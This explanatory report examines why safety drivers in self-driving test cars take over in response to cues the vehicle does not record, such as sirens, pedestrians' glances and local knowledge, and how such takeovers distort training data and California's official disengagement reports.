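# Safety-driver takeovers triggered by cues outside the vehicle's sensors

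## What a takeover is and what the vehicle records of it

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads often put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the automation and take control when something looks wrong. When the safety driver takes control on their own initiative, it is called a takeover. The car stores what its sensors and software were doing in the seconds around each takeover. Engineers, regulators and machine-learning teams later use this record to judge how well the automation drives, or to train a better version. But sometimes the driver acted on something they heard, remembered or expected that the record doesn't include.

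In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a test car is driving itself along a city street at 40 km/h towards a junction with a green light. Buildings hide the side street on the left. The safety driver hears a siren getting louder from that side and brakes hard. The ambulance turns off a block before the junction and never comes into view. The car has cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) but no microphone. When an engineer opens the record a week later, it shows a green light, a clear junction, a plan to continue at 40 km/h, and a brake press. The engineer can't tell from this record whether the driver was alert or just jumpy.

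### Who takes over, and when

*Order to Adopt*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought in during 2026, defines a safety driver, or "test driver", as someone who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the road, supervises both the vehicle and the automation, and can take over immediately. The owner of an ordinary car with driver assistance does much the same job with less practice.

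SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that California's rules cite, sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Up to level 2, the person in the driver's seat must supervise constantly, according to a summary chart from SAE International (2021). At level 3 they must drive when the system prompts them to, and at levels 4 and 5 the system will not prompt them. California's safety drivers sit in vehicles intended for levels 3 to 5. Much of the published evidence on takeovers comes from owners and commuters using level 1 or 2, who may take over simply to go faster. Safety drivers have less reason to do that, so the proportions in those studies do not apply directly to them.

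A disengagement occurs whenever the human or the system ends automated mode. Nordhoff (2024) uses the word this way in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. A takeover is a disengagement that the human initiates. If the software shuts itself off because a sensor has failed, that is a disengagement but not a takeover.

Sources use the term more loosely than this. California's former reporting rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered only failures of the technology and cases where safety required the driver to step in, so a takeover out of impatience was not a "disengagement". *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents 16,446 clips of "takeovers" from 364 drivers and includes every logged switch from automated to manual driving, some of which may be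 exits by the system. Anyone comparing counts from two sources has to check which events each one included.

The driver's action and the end of automated mode are also separate moments. Where the driver braked or steered, Wang and Zhou found that the action began while the automation was still on in 65.6% of cases. The last moments of automated driving in a record can therefore include the driver's braking or steering, though the median gap was only 0.08 seconds. Other interventions leave no pedal or steering input in the record, because a driver can cancel the automation with a button. Among 308 disengagements that Wang and Zhou examined closely, 12 had no recorded driver input from ten seconds before to two seconds after.

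### From the sensors to the log

The vehicle's software includes a perception stack, which turns raw sensor data into objects, lanes and signals, and a planner, which uses these to choose the vehicle's path and speed.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which runs in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. A neural network extracts features from seven cameras and lidar and merges them into a single overhead representation of the car's surroundings. Separate modules use this representation to detect objects, predict how they will move, and draw the lanes and road edges. The planner also uses it to propose 32 possible paths for the next six seconds. The software scores the paths, follows the best one, and repeats the whole process every tenth of a second.

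The perception stack discards information by design. A pedestrian who filled several thousand pixels may come out as a box with a position, a direction and a speed. How much the planner misses depends on the architecture. A planner that receives only the list of detected objects has just these boxes to work with, but the planner in the system that Ren and colleagues describe draws on the merged representation, which can hold more.

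A takeover log is the stored sensor data, system outputs and control inputs for the seconds before and after a takeover. The cars in China keep 60 seconds, half before the takeover and half after, with the sensor data, the model's outputs and the human's subsequent driving. Wang and Zhou keep 20 seconds and list the contents file by file. Each clip has one front-facing video, one file of identifiers and timestamps, and thirteen tables of signals. The tables cover speed, pedals and steering, the car's acceleration and rotation, the automation's commands and planned speeds, lane markings, and the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. The list includes no sound, no side or rear view, no record of where the driver was looking, and no field for the driver's reason for taking over. About two-thirds of the clips come from cars running the manufacturer's own assistance system, and those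 logs also omit which vehicle the system had internally selected to follow.

### Four ways for a cue to be hidden

A hidden cue is information about the situation that the learning system does not receive but that prompted the driver to take over. The learning system is the system someone will train on the takeover, and the definition is incomplete until they specify it. The information can go missing at four points.

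The siren is the clearest case because no sensor on the car registers sound. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the same mismatch as motivation. Human drivers listen for horns and screeching tyres, but a learner that gets only camera and lidar data may wrongly attribute the driver's reaction to something visible.

A pedestrian's glance is different, because the camera does capture it. Suppose a woman at the kerb looks over her shoulder, away from the car, and the safety driver takes this as a sign that she is about to step out. Her face is a few pixels wide in the image, and the perception stack outputs "pedestrian, standing, on pavement" and discards the rest. Wang and Zhou found a similar problem in real logs. In 97 of the 749 safety-critical takeovers they reviewed, a vehicle ahead was clearly visible on the video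 but was missing from the logged signals, late to appear in them, or inconsistent with them. They note that the recordings are not enough to determine which component was at fault. A car is also much larger than a glance, so we can infer little from this count about how often subtler cues are lost.

Sometimes the perception stack detects a cue but the planner doesn't use it. For example, the software might recognise the flashing hazard lights on a stopped van while the planner uses only the van's position and speed. This is a borderline case under the definition. If the hazard lights are not among the planner's inputs, the cue is hidden from the planner. If they are among its inputs but it gives them no weight, then strictly nothing is hidden. The planner is wrong, and the takeover is the sort of example that could correct it.

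Finally, the cue may come entirely from the driver's own knowledge. She knows that the school on the corner lets out at three, or that delivery drivers pull out of a certain alley without looking, and she slows down before there is anything to see, so better cameras would not help. Some of this knowledge could go into a map, but a map records lasting facts about a street, and much of what an experienced driver expects is less definite.

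The table shows how the answer changes with the system in question.

| Where the cue goes missing | Existing planner | Model trained on the perception stack's output | Model trained on raw sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor registers it | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| The perception stack drops it | hidden | hidden | present, perhaps faintly |
| The planner does not use it | hidden only if it is not an input | present | present |
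| It is in the driver's memory or expectations | hidden | hidden | hidden |

So a pedestrian's glance can be in the data even though the planner had no access to it. A person reviewing the video also counts as a system in this sense, and may spot what the perception stack lost.

A cue that no sensor registers need not do any harm if the sensors capture whatever causes it. Kumor and colleagues show this with a toy example. Three positions around a car (front, rear and side) each hold another vehicle or not, with even odds. A horn sounds when the number of occupied positions is odd, and the right move is to act exactly when it sounds, so the human driver only has to listen. A learner with no microphone but with cameras facing all three ways can count the vehicles and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, the learner is right half the time, whatever rule it follows. Whether the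 missing sound matters therefore depends on the car's other sensors. The example is extreme because losing sight of one position makes the other two useless. Real streets are rarely like this. A siren, for instance, often comes with other cars pulling over, which cameras can see.

### Takeovers with no visible cause and no hidden cue

An unexplained takeover is one for which reviewers find no cause in the log. The driver may have responded to a cue that the vehicle's sensors did not capture, but people also take over because they dislike how the car drives, because they do not trust it, or by accident.

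The best figures on why drivers intervene come from asking them. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent Porsches to company employees for a week of commuting. The cars had a level 1 system that controls speed but not steering. Drivers recorded a spoken reason on a smartphone after each intervention, because earlier work had found that vehicle data alone left the reasons ambiguous. The 17 drivers intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of interventions reflected personal preference, most often about speed. Another 27.7% were responses to traffic situations the system was not designed to handle, such as red lights, and 12.3% corrected wrong information from the map or the sensors. Accidental interventions made up 2.3%, and another 2.3% had no known reason.

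These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because the study counted small lever adjustments to the set speed as interventions, which are not takeovers in the sense used here, and because commuters on a familiar road can easily act on their preferences. Still, a reviewer with only the pedal and speed traces would have struggled to tell whether a driver wanted to go faster through a bend or knew something about the bend.

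The 27.7% belong in a separate category. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes mandatory takeovers, which the system's design requires, from voluntary ones within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions in which the system is meant to work. Anyone with a video of the light can explain a mandatory takeover at a red light, but it may seem unexplained to someone who has only the speed and brake pressure.

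Distrust is harder to classify. In interviews with 103 Tesla users, Nordhoff heard from people who switched the automation off because they expected it to fail, because a passenger was uncomfortable, or to avoid angering other drivers. Some had switched it off accidentally by applying too much force to the steering wheel, and some could not say why the system had disengaged. General unease about automation is not a hidden cue, since it carries no information about the junction ahead. But if a driver distrusts the car at this junction because she remembers it failing here last week, that memory is a hidden cue, because it tells her something about the situation that is not in the log of today's takeover. An angry driver honking behind the car is arguably a hidden cue as well.

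### Why the missing information distorts the rest

Hidden cues are a bigger problem than personal taste because they cause confounding, where an unrecorded factor influences both what the driver did and what would have happened next. In the siren case, that factor is the ambulance. The driver brakes because of its siren, and the car might have hit it.

A thousand recordings of cars approaching a clear junction on a green light might show most safety drivers letting the automation continue without incident and a few braking. If the drivers who braked had heard a siren and the others had heard nothing, the cars that continued are a poor guide to what would have happened if the cars that braked had continued instead. The braking would still seem needless from the recordings, because the junctions look the same and continuing was safe in all the other cases. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their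 own observations do not establish how a conflict would have developed had the automation stayed on.

Takeovers that reflect personal taste have a different effect. A driver who brakes because she likes to take junctions slowly has changed the action without there being any more danger on the cross street. Such takeovers make the records noisier and can teach a system to be slower than it needs to be, but they do not make a dangerous junction look safe. Taste and danger are not completely separate, though, since nervous drivers may be most nervous at junctions that really are dangerous.

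*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) divides unrecorded factors by whether the expert knows about them. Its example is airline pricing. The staff who set profit margins know about seasonal patterns and outside events that the dataset omits. They do not know about swings in operating costs when they set the margins, but those swings also affect the final price. The siren, like every hidden cue, is a factor the driver knows about. A gust of wind that pushes the car sideways as she turns the wheel is one she did not anticipate, and the recorded steering reflects both her action and the wind.

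A system that learns by copying the driver will link the braking to whichever recorded feature best predicts it. That feature is a proxy for the cue the vehicle didn't record, because the two tend to occur together. If other cars pull over when a siren sounds, their pulling over is a fairly good proxy for the siren. If most of the sirens in the training data came from one street beside a hospital, the proxy may be the hospital's sign.

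## Recognising the cues that drivers use and vehicles miss

A reviewer who knows what drivers tend to respond to is less likely to dismiss a takeover as jumpiness or attribute it to a proxy such as the hospital's sign. The table lists the main hidden cues, where each is usually lost, and what trace of it may remain in the log.

| Cue | Where it usually goes missing | What the log may still show |
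|---|---|---|
| Siren, horn, screeching tyres | No sensor registers it | Other cars pulling over, flashing lights some seconds later |
| Pedestrian's glance or posture | The perception stack drops it | The person in the stored video, a step towards the road a moment later |
| Another driver's wave or nod | The perception stack drops it | A car that waits although it has priority |
| Knowledge of the street | It is in the driver's memory | Repeated takeovers at one place or time of day |
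| Hazard expected from something visible | It is in the driver's expectations | The ball or the parked bus, and sometimes the hazard itself after the takeover |
| Worried passenger | No sensor registers it | A jolt or swerve just before the takeover |
| Angry driver behind | No sensor registers it, if the car records neither sound nor the rear view | A long wait at a clear junction |

It is unclear whether drivers use these cues, and how early, because hardly any of the research involves safety drivers. Most studies observe or question pedestrians and ordinary motorists, so they can show that a cue is available and that people react to it, but not how many takeovers it causes.

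### Sirens, horns and tyres

Whether a driver hears a siren depends on how loud the siren is at the car, how much of the sound the closed car blocks, and how noisy the cabin is.

Jones, Quindry and Rinkinen (*Summary Report on Emergency Vehicle Sirens*, 1974) recorded the output of sirens in an echo-free room for the US National Bureau of Standards. To find how much sound each of 23 closed cars kept out, they played noise from a loudspeaker outside, measured it at the driver's headrest, and compared this with a reading taken at the same spot without the car. They also drove the cars along a motorway and through town, first with the air conditioning off and then with its fan on high, to record the noise over which a driver would have to hear a siren.

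In open air, a sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. So if one car keeps out 6 decibels more than another and the two are equally noisy inside, the driver of the better-insulated car has to be at about half the distance to hear the same siren. This estimate is less reliable on city streets, where buildings block and reflect sound. Jones and colleagues also used cars that are now half a century old, and they measured sound levels but did not test people listening, which they call a necessary next step.

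Drivers probably hear sirens less well in newer cars. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) states that sirens lose effectiveness as cars become more soundproof, though its simulator experiment tested alerts inside the car, not whether drivers could hear a siren. The paper also reports surveys of 309 simulator participants, who preferred to know about an emergency vehicle 15 to 20 seconds before it caught up with them. Sirens probably do not reliably give drivers in closed cars that much notice. SAE's engineering standard *Emergency Vehicle Sirens* (2002) warns that there is no assurance that all motorists will hear a siren, recognise it or react quickly enough.

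Window position and fan speed can affect whether a safety driver hears a siren, which matters when comparing takeovers with occasions when nobody took over. Suppose two safety drivers approach the same junction with the same ambulance coming, and one has the fan on high. She hears nothing and lets the car continue. A reviewer could mistake her log for evidence that continuing was safe, when she was lucky. Wang and Zhou do not list window position or fan speed among the signals for their takeover clips, so a reviewer with similar logs could not tell which driver had the fan on high.

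Drivers who hear a siren may not know where it is. *Investigating the Improvement of the Localisation Propensity and Impact* (2011) attributes this difficulty to both the sound patterns of sirens and the surrounding noise. A siren from a side street may be one of the easier ones to locate. In *Superior side sound localisation performance in a full-chassis driving simulator*, Achtemeier, Craig and colleagues (2020) had 29 people locate sounds while sitting in a complete car body, and the participants did best with sounds from the side. However, the study used sounds in a simulator, not a siren echoing between buildings. A driver who can't locate the siren will probably slow down and look around, and the log will show mild braking without indicating what the driver was responding to.

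For horns and screeching tyres there is less to go on, since Kumor and colleagues mention them only as motivation.

### Glances, gestures and posture

Many pedestrians believe they look drivers in the eye before crossing. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* cites earlier research at a zebra crossing without lights, where 84% of those questioned said they tried to make eye contact. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) reports a figure of 66% from an online survey. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reports only 27% among people who had just crossed a road in Leeds, Athens or Munich and were asked how they had signalled their intention. The questions and the places differed, but people are probably more accurate about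 the crossing they have just made than about their habits.

AlAdawy and colleagues then tested whether eye contact is possible. They showed 360 people photographs of a car at distances from 5 to 30 metres, in nine kinds of light. Half the participants had to say whether there was a driver, and the other half had to say where the driver was looking. At 15 metres, 91% of the answers about the driver's gaze were "I can't see", and at 5 metres about 60% still were. When people did judge the gaze, they were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A photograph on a screen shows less than a person at the kerb would see, so people may be able to make out a driver's gaze from somewhat farther away in real traffic. Even so, the result casts serious doubt on the idea that pedestrians and drivers routinely coordinate by eye contact.

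Windscreen reflections affect a safety driver looking out at a pedestrian much less than a pedestrian looking in, because the pedestrian is usually in daylight. Distance still limits what the driver can see. At 40 km/h a car covers 15 metres in about 1.4 seconds, so if she could make out a pedestrian's eyes only at that distance, she would barely have time to react. She more likely relies on the turn of the head or the way the person is standing, which she can see from further away.

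Some evidence suggests that drivers respond to other road users' eye contact and movements. *A qualitative focus groups study* cites research in which drivers approached a crossing faster, and braked less gradually, when they had no eye contact with the pedestrian. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, summarise a study by Mohammadi and colleagues of encounters between drivers and cyclists at a Swedish junction. The drivers relied on how the cyclist was moving, but they were also influenced in giving way by whether the cyclist glanced at the car or kept pedalling.

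A pedestrian's glance may also signal her intention to cross earlier than her walking speed does. Lee and Domeyer describe an experiment by Theisen and colleagues in which people walked on a treadmill in virtual reality and crossed a simulated road. Head movements were the main sign of intention to cross at the start of the encounter, and walking speed became informative later. If real streets are similar, a planner that receives only a pedestrian's position and speed will detect her intention later than an attentive driver does, and the log will show the driver braking for somebody who is standing still.

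In the 701 encounters that Lee and colleagues observed, 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. Since nearly everyone looks, a driver learns little from a look and has more reason to worry about someone who doesn't, like the woman at the kerb who glances over her shoulder, away from the car. A missing look is also harder to recover as a cue, because a reviewer has to notice something that did not happen.

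The contrary findings are strongest for deliberate signals. Lee and colleagues saw about 6% of pedestrians and 4% of drivers use a hand gesture, and fewer than 1% of vehicles sound a horn or flash their lights. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, similarly found from video of busy traffic that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent", that eye contact played no major role, and that the motion of the vehicles mattered more. However, Lee and colleagues observed roads with 50 km/h limits outside the rush hour, and they expect more signalling at low speeds or where two people are each waiting for the other to go, a deadlock that test cars also get into. They also dropped a category for clear eye contact after a pilot because observers could not establish it with confidence, so their figures do not show how often it occurs.

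Eye-tracking avoids this difficulty. Onkhar's dissertation on eye contact in traffic, *From sight to insight* (2025), describes a study by Nathanael and colleagues that recorded where drivers on city streets were looking. Pedestrians looked towards the car in 65% of encounters, and in 11% of encounters the driver was also looking at the pedestrian's face. In almost all of that 11%, eye contact alone settled who would go first. Eye contact therefore seems to be uncommon but sometimes decisive. Encounters where it is decisive could be more common in a takeover log, which is a selection of unusual moments, than on the street at large.

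Other drivers are harder to read than pedestrians. Onkhar mentions a survey of 3,857 drivers whose reasons for making or avoiding eye contact fell into fifteen categories. Some pretend not to have seen the other car in order to get priority, so a safety driver who brakes because a van driver seems not to have seen the car may have been deceived. On motorways, drivers seem to get most of their information from the visible traffic. In a diary study of lane changes by Felbel and colleagues, which Lee and Domeyer summarise, 42% of the communication that drivers described was movement, 45% was context such as the spacing of vehicles, and only 13% was explicit signals such as indicators. An ordinary log contains much of this information.

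Safety drivers can also create the hazard they then respond to. Onkhar showed 1,835 people animated videos of an approaching car and had them press a key whenever they felt safe to cross. The car's motion had the largest effect, but people were more willing to cross when the driver looked at them, especially if the look began as the car braked. In a test car, the person behind the wheel can look at a pedestrian while having no influence on what the car will do. If the pedestrian takes the look as permission and steps out, the safety driver brakes, but an exterior camera would record only the pedestrian stepping out. Because a safety driver watches the road and probably looks like any other motorist, pedestrians may not discount the look as they might if the person at the wheel were plainly not driving. In the survey behind *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle*, people said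 they would check for eye contact less often when the person in an automated car was passive and not watching the road.

Even a sincere report of a glance can be wrong. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that pedestrians make up the eye contact afterwards, inferring from the car slowing that the driver must have seen them. About a third of their participants stopped believing they could see through windscreens once they had tried it. Drivers may well make up glances in the same way. A safety driver who remembers that a pedestrian "wasn't looking" may have reacted to her leaning forward, which the log could contain. The reviewer would then search for a hidden cue that played no part in the takeover.

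### Interviews with 103 Tesla users

The remaining cues depend more on what drivers know and expect. The fullest source on them is Nordhoff's interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot, which was mainly for motorways, and FSD Beta, which extended the automation to other roads. Nordhoff recruited the users through online forums and social media and interviewed them over Zoom, asking open questions about whether and why they switched the systems off, and when the systems switched themselves off. The group was 91% male, with an average age of 42, and 30% were engineers.

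Nordhoff coded the answers using an existing classification of disengagement causes and added categories that the transcripts suggested. Each subcategory needed at least five respondents, and there were 35 subcategories in total. A program then searched the transcripts for a key term for the reason within ten words of a key term for the disengagement, and counted each such pair as a mention. It found 149 mentions of objects and events in the road, 138 of failures the driver anticipated, 28 of passengers' discomfort and 12 of other road users' anger.

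These counts show how often words occur together in transcripts, not how often drivers take over. A talkative respondent telling one story can add more to the total than someone who takes over every day for the sake of a nervous passenger but mentions it once. The method also produces odd results. The highest count, 186, is for a miscellaneous category of turns, perhaps partly because people also talk about "turning off" the system. Embarrassment has a count of only 2, although the article quotes three people describing it.

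The count for objects and events is the largest of the four, but it is the least relevant to cues that the vehicle's sensors miss. It includes occasions when the automation switched itself off, and the objects include potholes, parked cars and roadworks, all of which a camera can see.

Nordhoff did not check whether respondents had identified their reasons correctly, and people who volunteer through Tesla forums are not typical drivers. Tesla has also replaced the software since, so some of the failures these drivers learned to expect may be gone. The interviews are useful for identifying what can prompt a takeover, but not for estimating how often it does.

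### Knowledge of the street

Local knowledge, such as when a school lets out or where people run red lights, gives a driver the earliest warning of any cue in this section.

At the junctions in Leeds and Athens that Lee and colleagues observed, nearly 40% of pedestrians walked into the road without stopping first, compared with 3% at the junction in Munich. A person walking towards the kerb is therefore much more likely to step straight out at the Leeds junction than at the Munich one, and a driver who knows the junction can allow for that. The junctions also differ in layout, so this isn't simply a matter of national habits. Informal rules can depend on finer details too. Lee and Domeyer describe German research by Zhang and Theisen on junctions where traffic from the right has priority. Cyclists disregarded the rule more often than drivers did, and both groups were more likely to give up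 their priority if they arrived later or were turning right.

There is much less evidence that drivers take over because of local knowledge. When Lee and colleagues asked pedestrians what else they had used in deciding to cross, one person in Leeds named knowledge of what normally happens there. Nordhoff's respondents talk mostly about a different kind of local knowledge, which is knowing where the automation goes wrong. One described coaxing the car through each junction and remembering for next time that it "might get confused" there. Another tried every software update on the same stretches of road. This second kind of knowledge goes out of date when an update fixes the fault. The driver may keep taking over at that junction for a while, and the log will show the new software driving without a fault until she does.

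Drivers can also take over because they lack local knowledge. Some of Nordhoff's respondents switched the automation off on unfamiliar roads because they had not yet seen how it performed there. This reason is closer to general distrust than to a cue hidden from the vehicle.

These cues might be identifiable from a collection of logs, though not from a single one, since position and time are easy to record. If several safety drivers slow down beside the same school at three o'clock, they probably know something the vehicle doesn't, but if only one does, it could equally be personal preference. Agreement is weaker evidence when the drivers work for the same company, because they talk to each other and can all pick up a habit that began with one driver's bad experience.

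### Hazards the driver expects

A driver brakes when a ball rolls into the road because a child may be running after it, or slows beside a stopped bus because a car could pull out from behind it. She is applying general experience to something in plain view and doesn't need to know the street, so the cue is only partly hidden from the vehicle. The camera records the ball, though the perception stack may discard it as too small to matter, and the bus is almost certainly in the log. The child and the car are not in the log, because the driver is only anticipating them.

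Researchers usually study this skill with video clips or driving simulators. Learner drivers in Great Britain have to pass a video test in which they watch traffic and click when they see a hazard developing, with earlier clicks earning more points. Experienced drivers have often responded sooner than beginners on tests like these, though not in every study.

Someone who does well on the test has only a silent or nearly silent film and her own experience to work from. The early signs of the hazards must therefore be in the video, so a model trained on raw sensor data has some chance of learning them, though it has no such chance with a siren. But the clips are chosen because a hazard develops in them, and the viewer knows that one is coming. They do not show how often a safety driver on an ordinary shift takes over because she expects a hazard, or how often that hazard would have appeared.

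Most of Nordhoff's 138 mentions of anticipated failure concern drivers who expected the car to make a mistake. One was waiting to turn right while a woman stood at the crossing, and thought the car would drive at her when the light changed. When it changed, the car turned towards her. Other drivers took over without learning whether they had needed to. One who did so to avoid a head-on collision thought the car would probably have corrected itself, but had not wanted to find out. Nordhoff accepts that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary.

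The two sorts of expectation leave different records. If the driver reacts to what the car is doing, such as edging out or turning the wheel the wrong way, the log records the movement and often the planned speed or path. If she reacts to what the street might do, the log may be almost empty, and the earlier she acts, the emptier it will be. If she brakes for a ball before a child is visible, the log shows only that she braked for a ball, whereas anyone could understand the record if she had waited until the child appeared. The seconds after the takeover are worth reviewing because the child may run out in front of the slowed car. If no child appears, that doesn't prove the driver wrong, because braking for a ball is sensible even though most are not followed by a child.

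### Passengers and other drivers

Passengers can notice hazards that the driver misses. One of Nordhoff's respondents did not notice an object in the road until a fiancé pointed it out, and believed that the car would have hit it. A log without cabin audio will not include the spoken warning, but the video may show the object, in which case a reviewer can work out why the driver took over without knowing who spotted it.

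More often in the interviews, the passenger is unhappy. People told Nordhoff that they used the automation less with family on board, and one reported that his wife had threatened divorce if he used FSD Beta with her in the car again. A takeover for this reason resembles one that reflects the driver's own taste. The passenger's face gives the driver information that the car lacks, but that information is about comfort and is usually little help in judging whether the car was going to hit anything. The discomfort may still have a cause that the car can record. Nordhoff links it to harsh and erratic movements, which will show in the car's acceleration and steering signals.

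Drivers sometimes switch off the automation before anyone complains, because they predict how its behaviour will make other people feel. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), an earlier account of the same interviews, describes this as "theory of mind". One respondent saw a woman with a dog on a corner and switched the system off because it might make a silly turn in front of her. Another attributed most of their disengagements to the feelings of other motorists. No sensor could have picked up the cue in such cases, because it was the driver's prediction of a reaction that had not yet happened.

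One respondent switched the system off whenever another car followed too closely, for fear of either an accident or an angry driver. These reasons have different implications for training a system on the takeover. Anger is unpleasant, but a car close behind makes sudden braking dangerous, which changes what the automation should do. Wang and Zhou's clips show only the view ahead, so a takeover caused by a tailgater would look like a driver speeding up or pulling aside on a clear road for no reason.

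All these accounts come from people driving their own cars. Safety drivers have the same traffic behind them, but they are less likely to have a worried spouse beside them and have been told to expect odd behaviour from the vehicle.

### How much of this is anecdote

The best-supported cue is the movement of a pedestrian's or cyclist's head and body. Observation, eye-tracking and experiments all show that road users look towards approaching cars, and there is some direct evidence that drivers adjust to this. The same research is good reason to doubt a report that relies on eye contact at long distance or on frequent waving.

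Drivers clearly hear sirens, but it is not well established how far away they notice one from inside a modern closed car. Hazard anticipation is a skill that researchers can measure in the laboratory, but they don't know what share of real takeovers it accounts for. The evidence that local knowledge, passengers and angry drivers cause takeovers comes largely from interviews, and for safety drivers it is little better than anecdote. A reviewer can reasonably treat any of these as a possible explanation for a takeover, but needs some sign of it in the particular case to prefer it over the others.

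## Reading official disengagement reports

The engineer who reviews the siren takeover has the log, but people outside the company usually have only an official report, which may give the cause in a few words. The analyses discussed here all use reports from California, where companies that test self-driving cars have had to report disengagements since 2014. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, an article on the early reports, describes California as the only state with such a requirement.

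### What companies had to report until 2026

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations required every company with a permit to test on public roads to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual report covering December to November. If a safety driver was on board, the company had to report a disengagement when the technology failed, or when safe operation required the driver to take manual control immediately.

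Companies could interpret "required" differently. In the siren case, the driver needed to brake for safety based on what she knew, but the ambulance turned off before the junction, so braking turned out to be unnecessary. The rule did not specify whether to judge the need for a takeover by what the driver knew or by what actually happened.

In practice, each company used its own definition of a disengagement, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation. The study cites a 2021 press article reporting that Waymo simulated what would have happened without each intervention and left out those where nothing bad would have followed. If a driver took over after hearing a siren that the car's sensors missed, a simulation built from the car's log would contain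 a green light and an empty junction. The simulated car would cross safely, so Waymo would not report the takeover to the DMV. The same filter removes a nervous driver's needless braking, which is presumably its purpose.

According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to report disengagements that occurred during testing on private roads, in other states, in simulation or with systems below level 3. They also did not have to report those that occurred while driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service.

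For each disengagement, the company reported the date, the vehicle, who initiated it (the technology, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and a plain-language description of the cause. It gave the location only as a type of road, such as "street" or "freeway", and the rule did not require the time of day. Repeated takeovers beside the same school at three o'clock would therefore be hard to pick out from thousands of other "street" entries.

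The description had to cover facts such as weather, traffic, construction, emergencies and collisions. A company could mention an ambulance under "emergencies", but the rule did not require companies to say what the driver had noticed or whether the vehicle had detected it too. Many companies wrote very little. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) reproduces examples including "Disengage for a software discrepancy" from Waymo and "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion" from Uber, either of which could describe the siren takeover.

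### What the 2026 rules changed

California no longer requires disengagement reports. The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026, the same date as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For cars with a safety driver, companies must now file monthly reports of takeovers made in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV defines this as a malfunction in the automation or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. This requirement began on 26 August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect.

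The reports published in February 2026, which cover the year to November 2025, are therefore probably the last under the old reporting requirement. Takeovers between December 2025 and late August 2026 seem to be covered by neither the old requirement nor the new one. The DMV's press release cites the old requirement as section 227.56, but that number now belongs to the new one.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the change. Companies had argued that safety drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons that don't indicate a failure of the automation, and the department agreed. It wanted data on performance problems, not on "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". The department also describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. That is broader than the text of section 227.50, so companies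 may well have disagreed about what counted.

The new duty probably excludes most takeovers prompted by hidden cues. If a car has no microphone and continues through a green light as a siren approaches, it is working as designed, so not hearing the siren is hardly a malfunction. A company could argue the opposite, because the definition includes situations where the automation's performance is "degraded or inhibited". A driver who slows because she remembers when the school lets out is not responding to any failure.

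The new reports are better in other respects. Companies must include every qualifying takeover regardless of simulation results, so they cannot apply the filter attributed to Waymo. They must also give the time and the coordinates to four decimal places, which locates each takeover to within about 11 metres. That is precise enough to reveal repeated takeovers beside one school, but a takeover based on local knowledge is unlikely to qualify for the report.

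Companies now choose causes from a fixed list: software, hardware, other road users' actions, weather, road or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies and collisions. As before, they must add a description that a non-technical reader can understand. The list has no entry for the driver's own judgement. Companies no longer have to report who initiated the disengagement, since the rule covers only takeovers by safety drivers.

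Companies must separately report some hard braking in automated mode, along with the type of object the automation recognised as the trigger. The siren takeover would not count, because the driver's braking ended automated mode.

The rules also require a company applying to test without a driver to certify that its system is designed to detect and respond to active emergency vehicles. Takeovers prompted by sirens during earlier testing would be useful evidence on this point, but the monthly reports probably won't include them.

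### How researchers have coded the causes

Researchers count causes by sorting the companies' descriptions into categories, which is called coding. The three analyses in the table cover vehicles tested in 2023 or earlier, so their percentages do not describe current systems.

| Analysis | Period of the reports | Reports analysed | Started by drivers | Largest cause categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
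| Boggs and colleagues (2020) | September 2014 to November 2018 | 5,731 | 75% | Planning 35%, software and hardware 26%, perception 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2014 to 2020 | 14,282, of which 9,511 appear in the table of causes | over 80% | Control 25%, planning 23%, the safety driver 16% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022 and 2023 | 14,778 | 86% | Prediction 24%, planning 21%, perception 17%, system faults 17% |

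"Control" here means carrying out the planned movement, for example by braking or steering. "Prediction" means forecasting what other road users will do. Neither Boggs and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues have a separate category for prediction, so the rows differ partly because the classification schemes differ.

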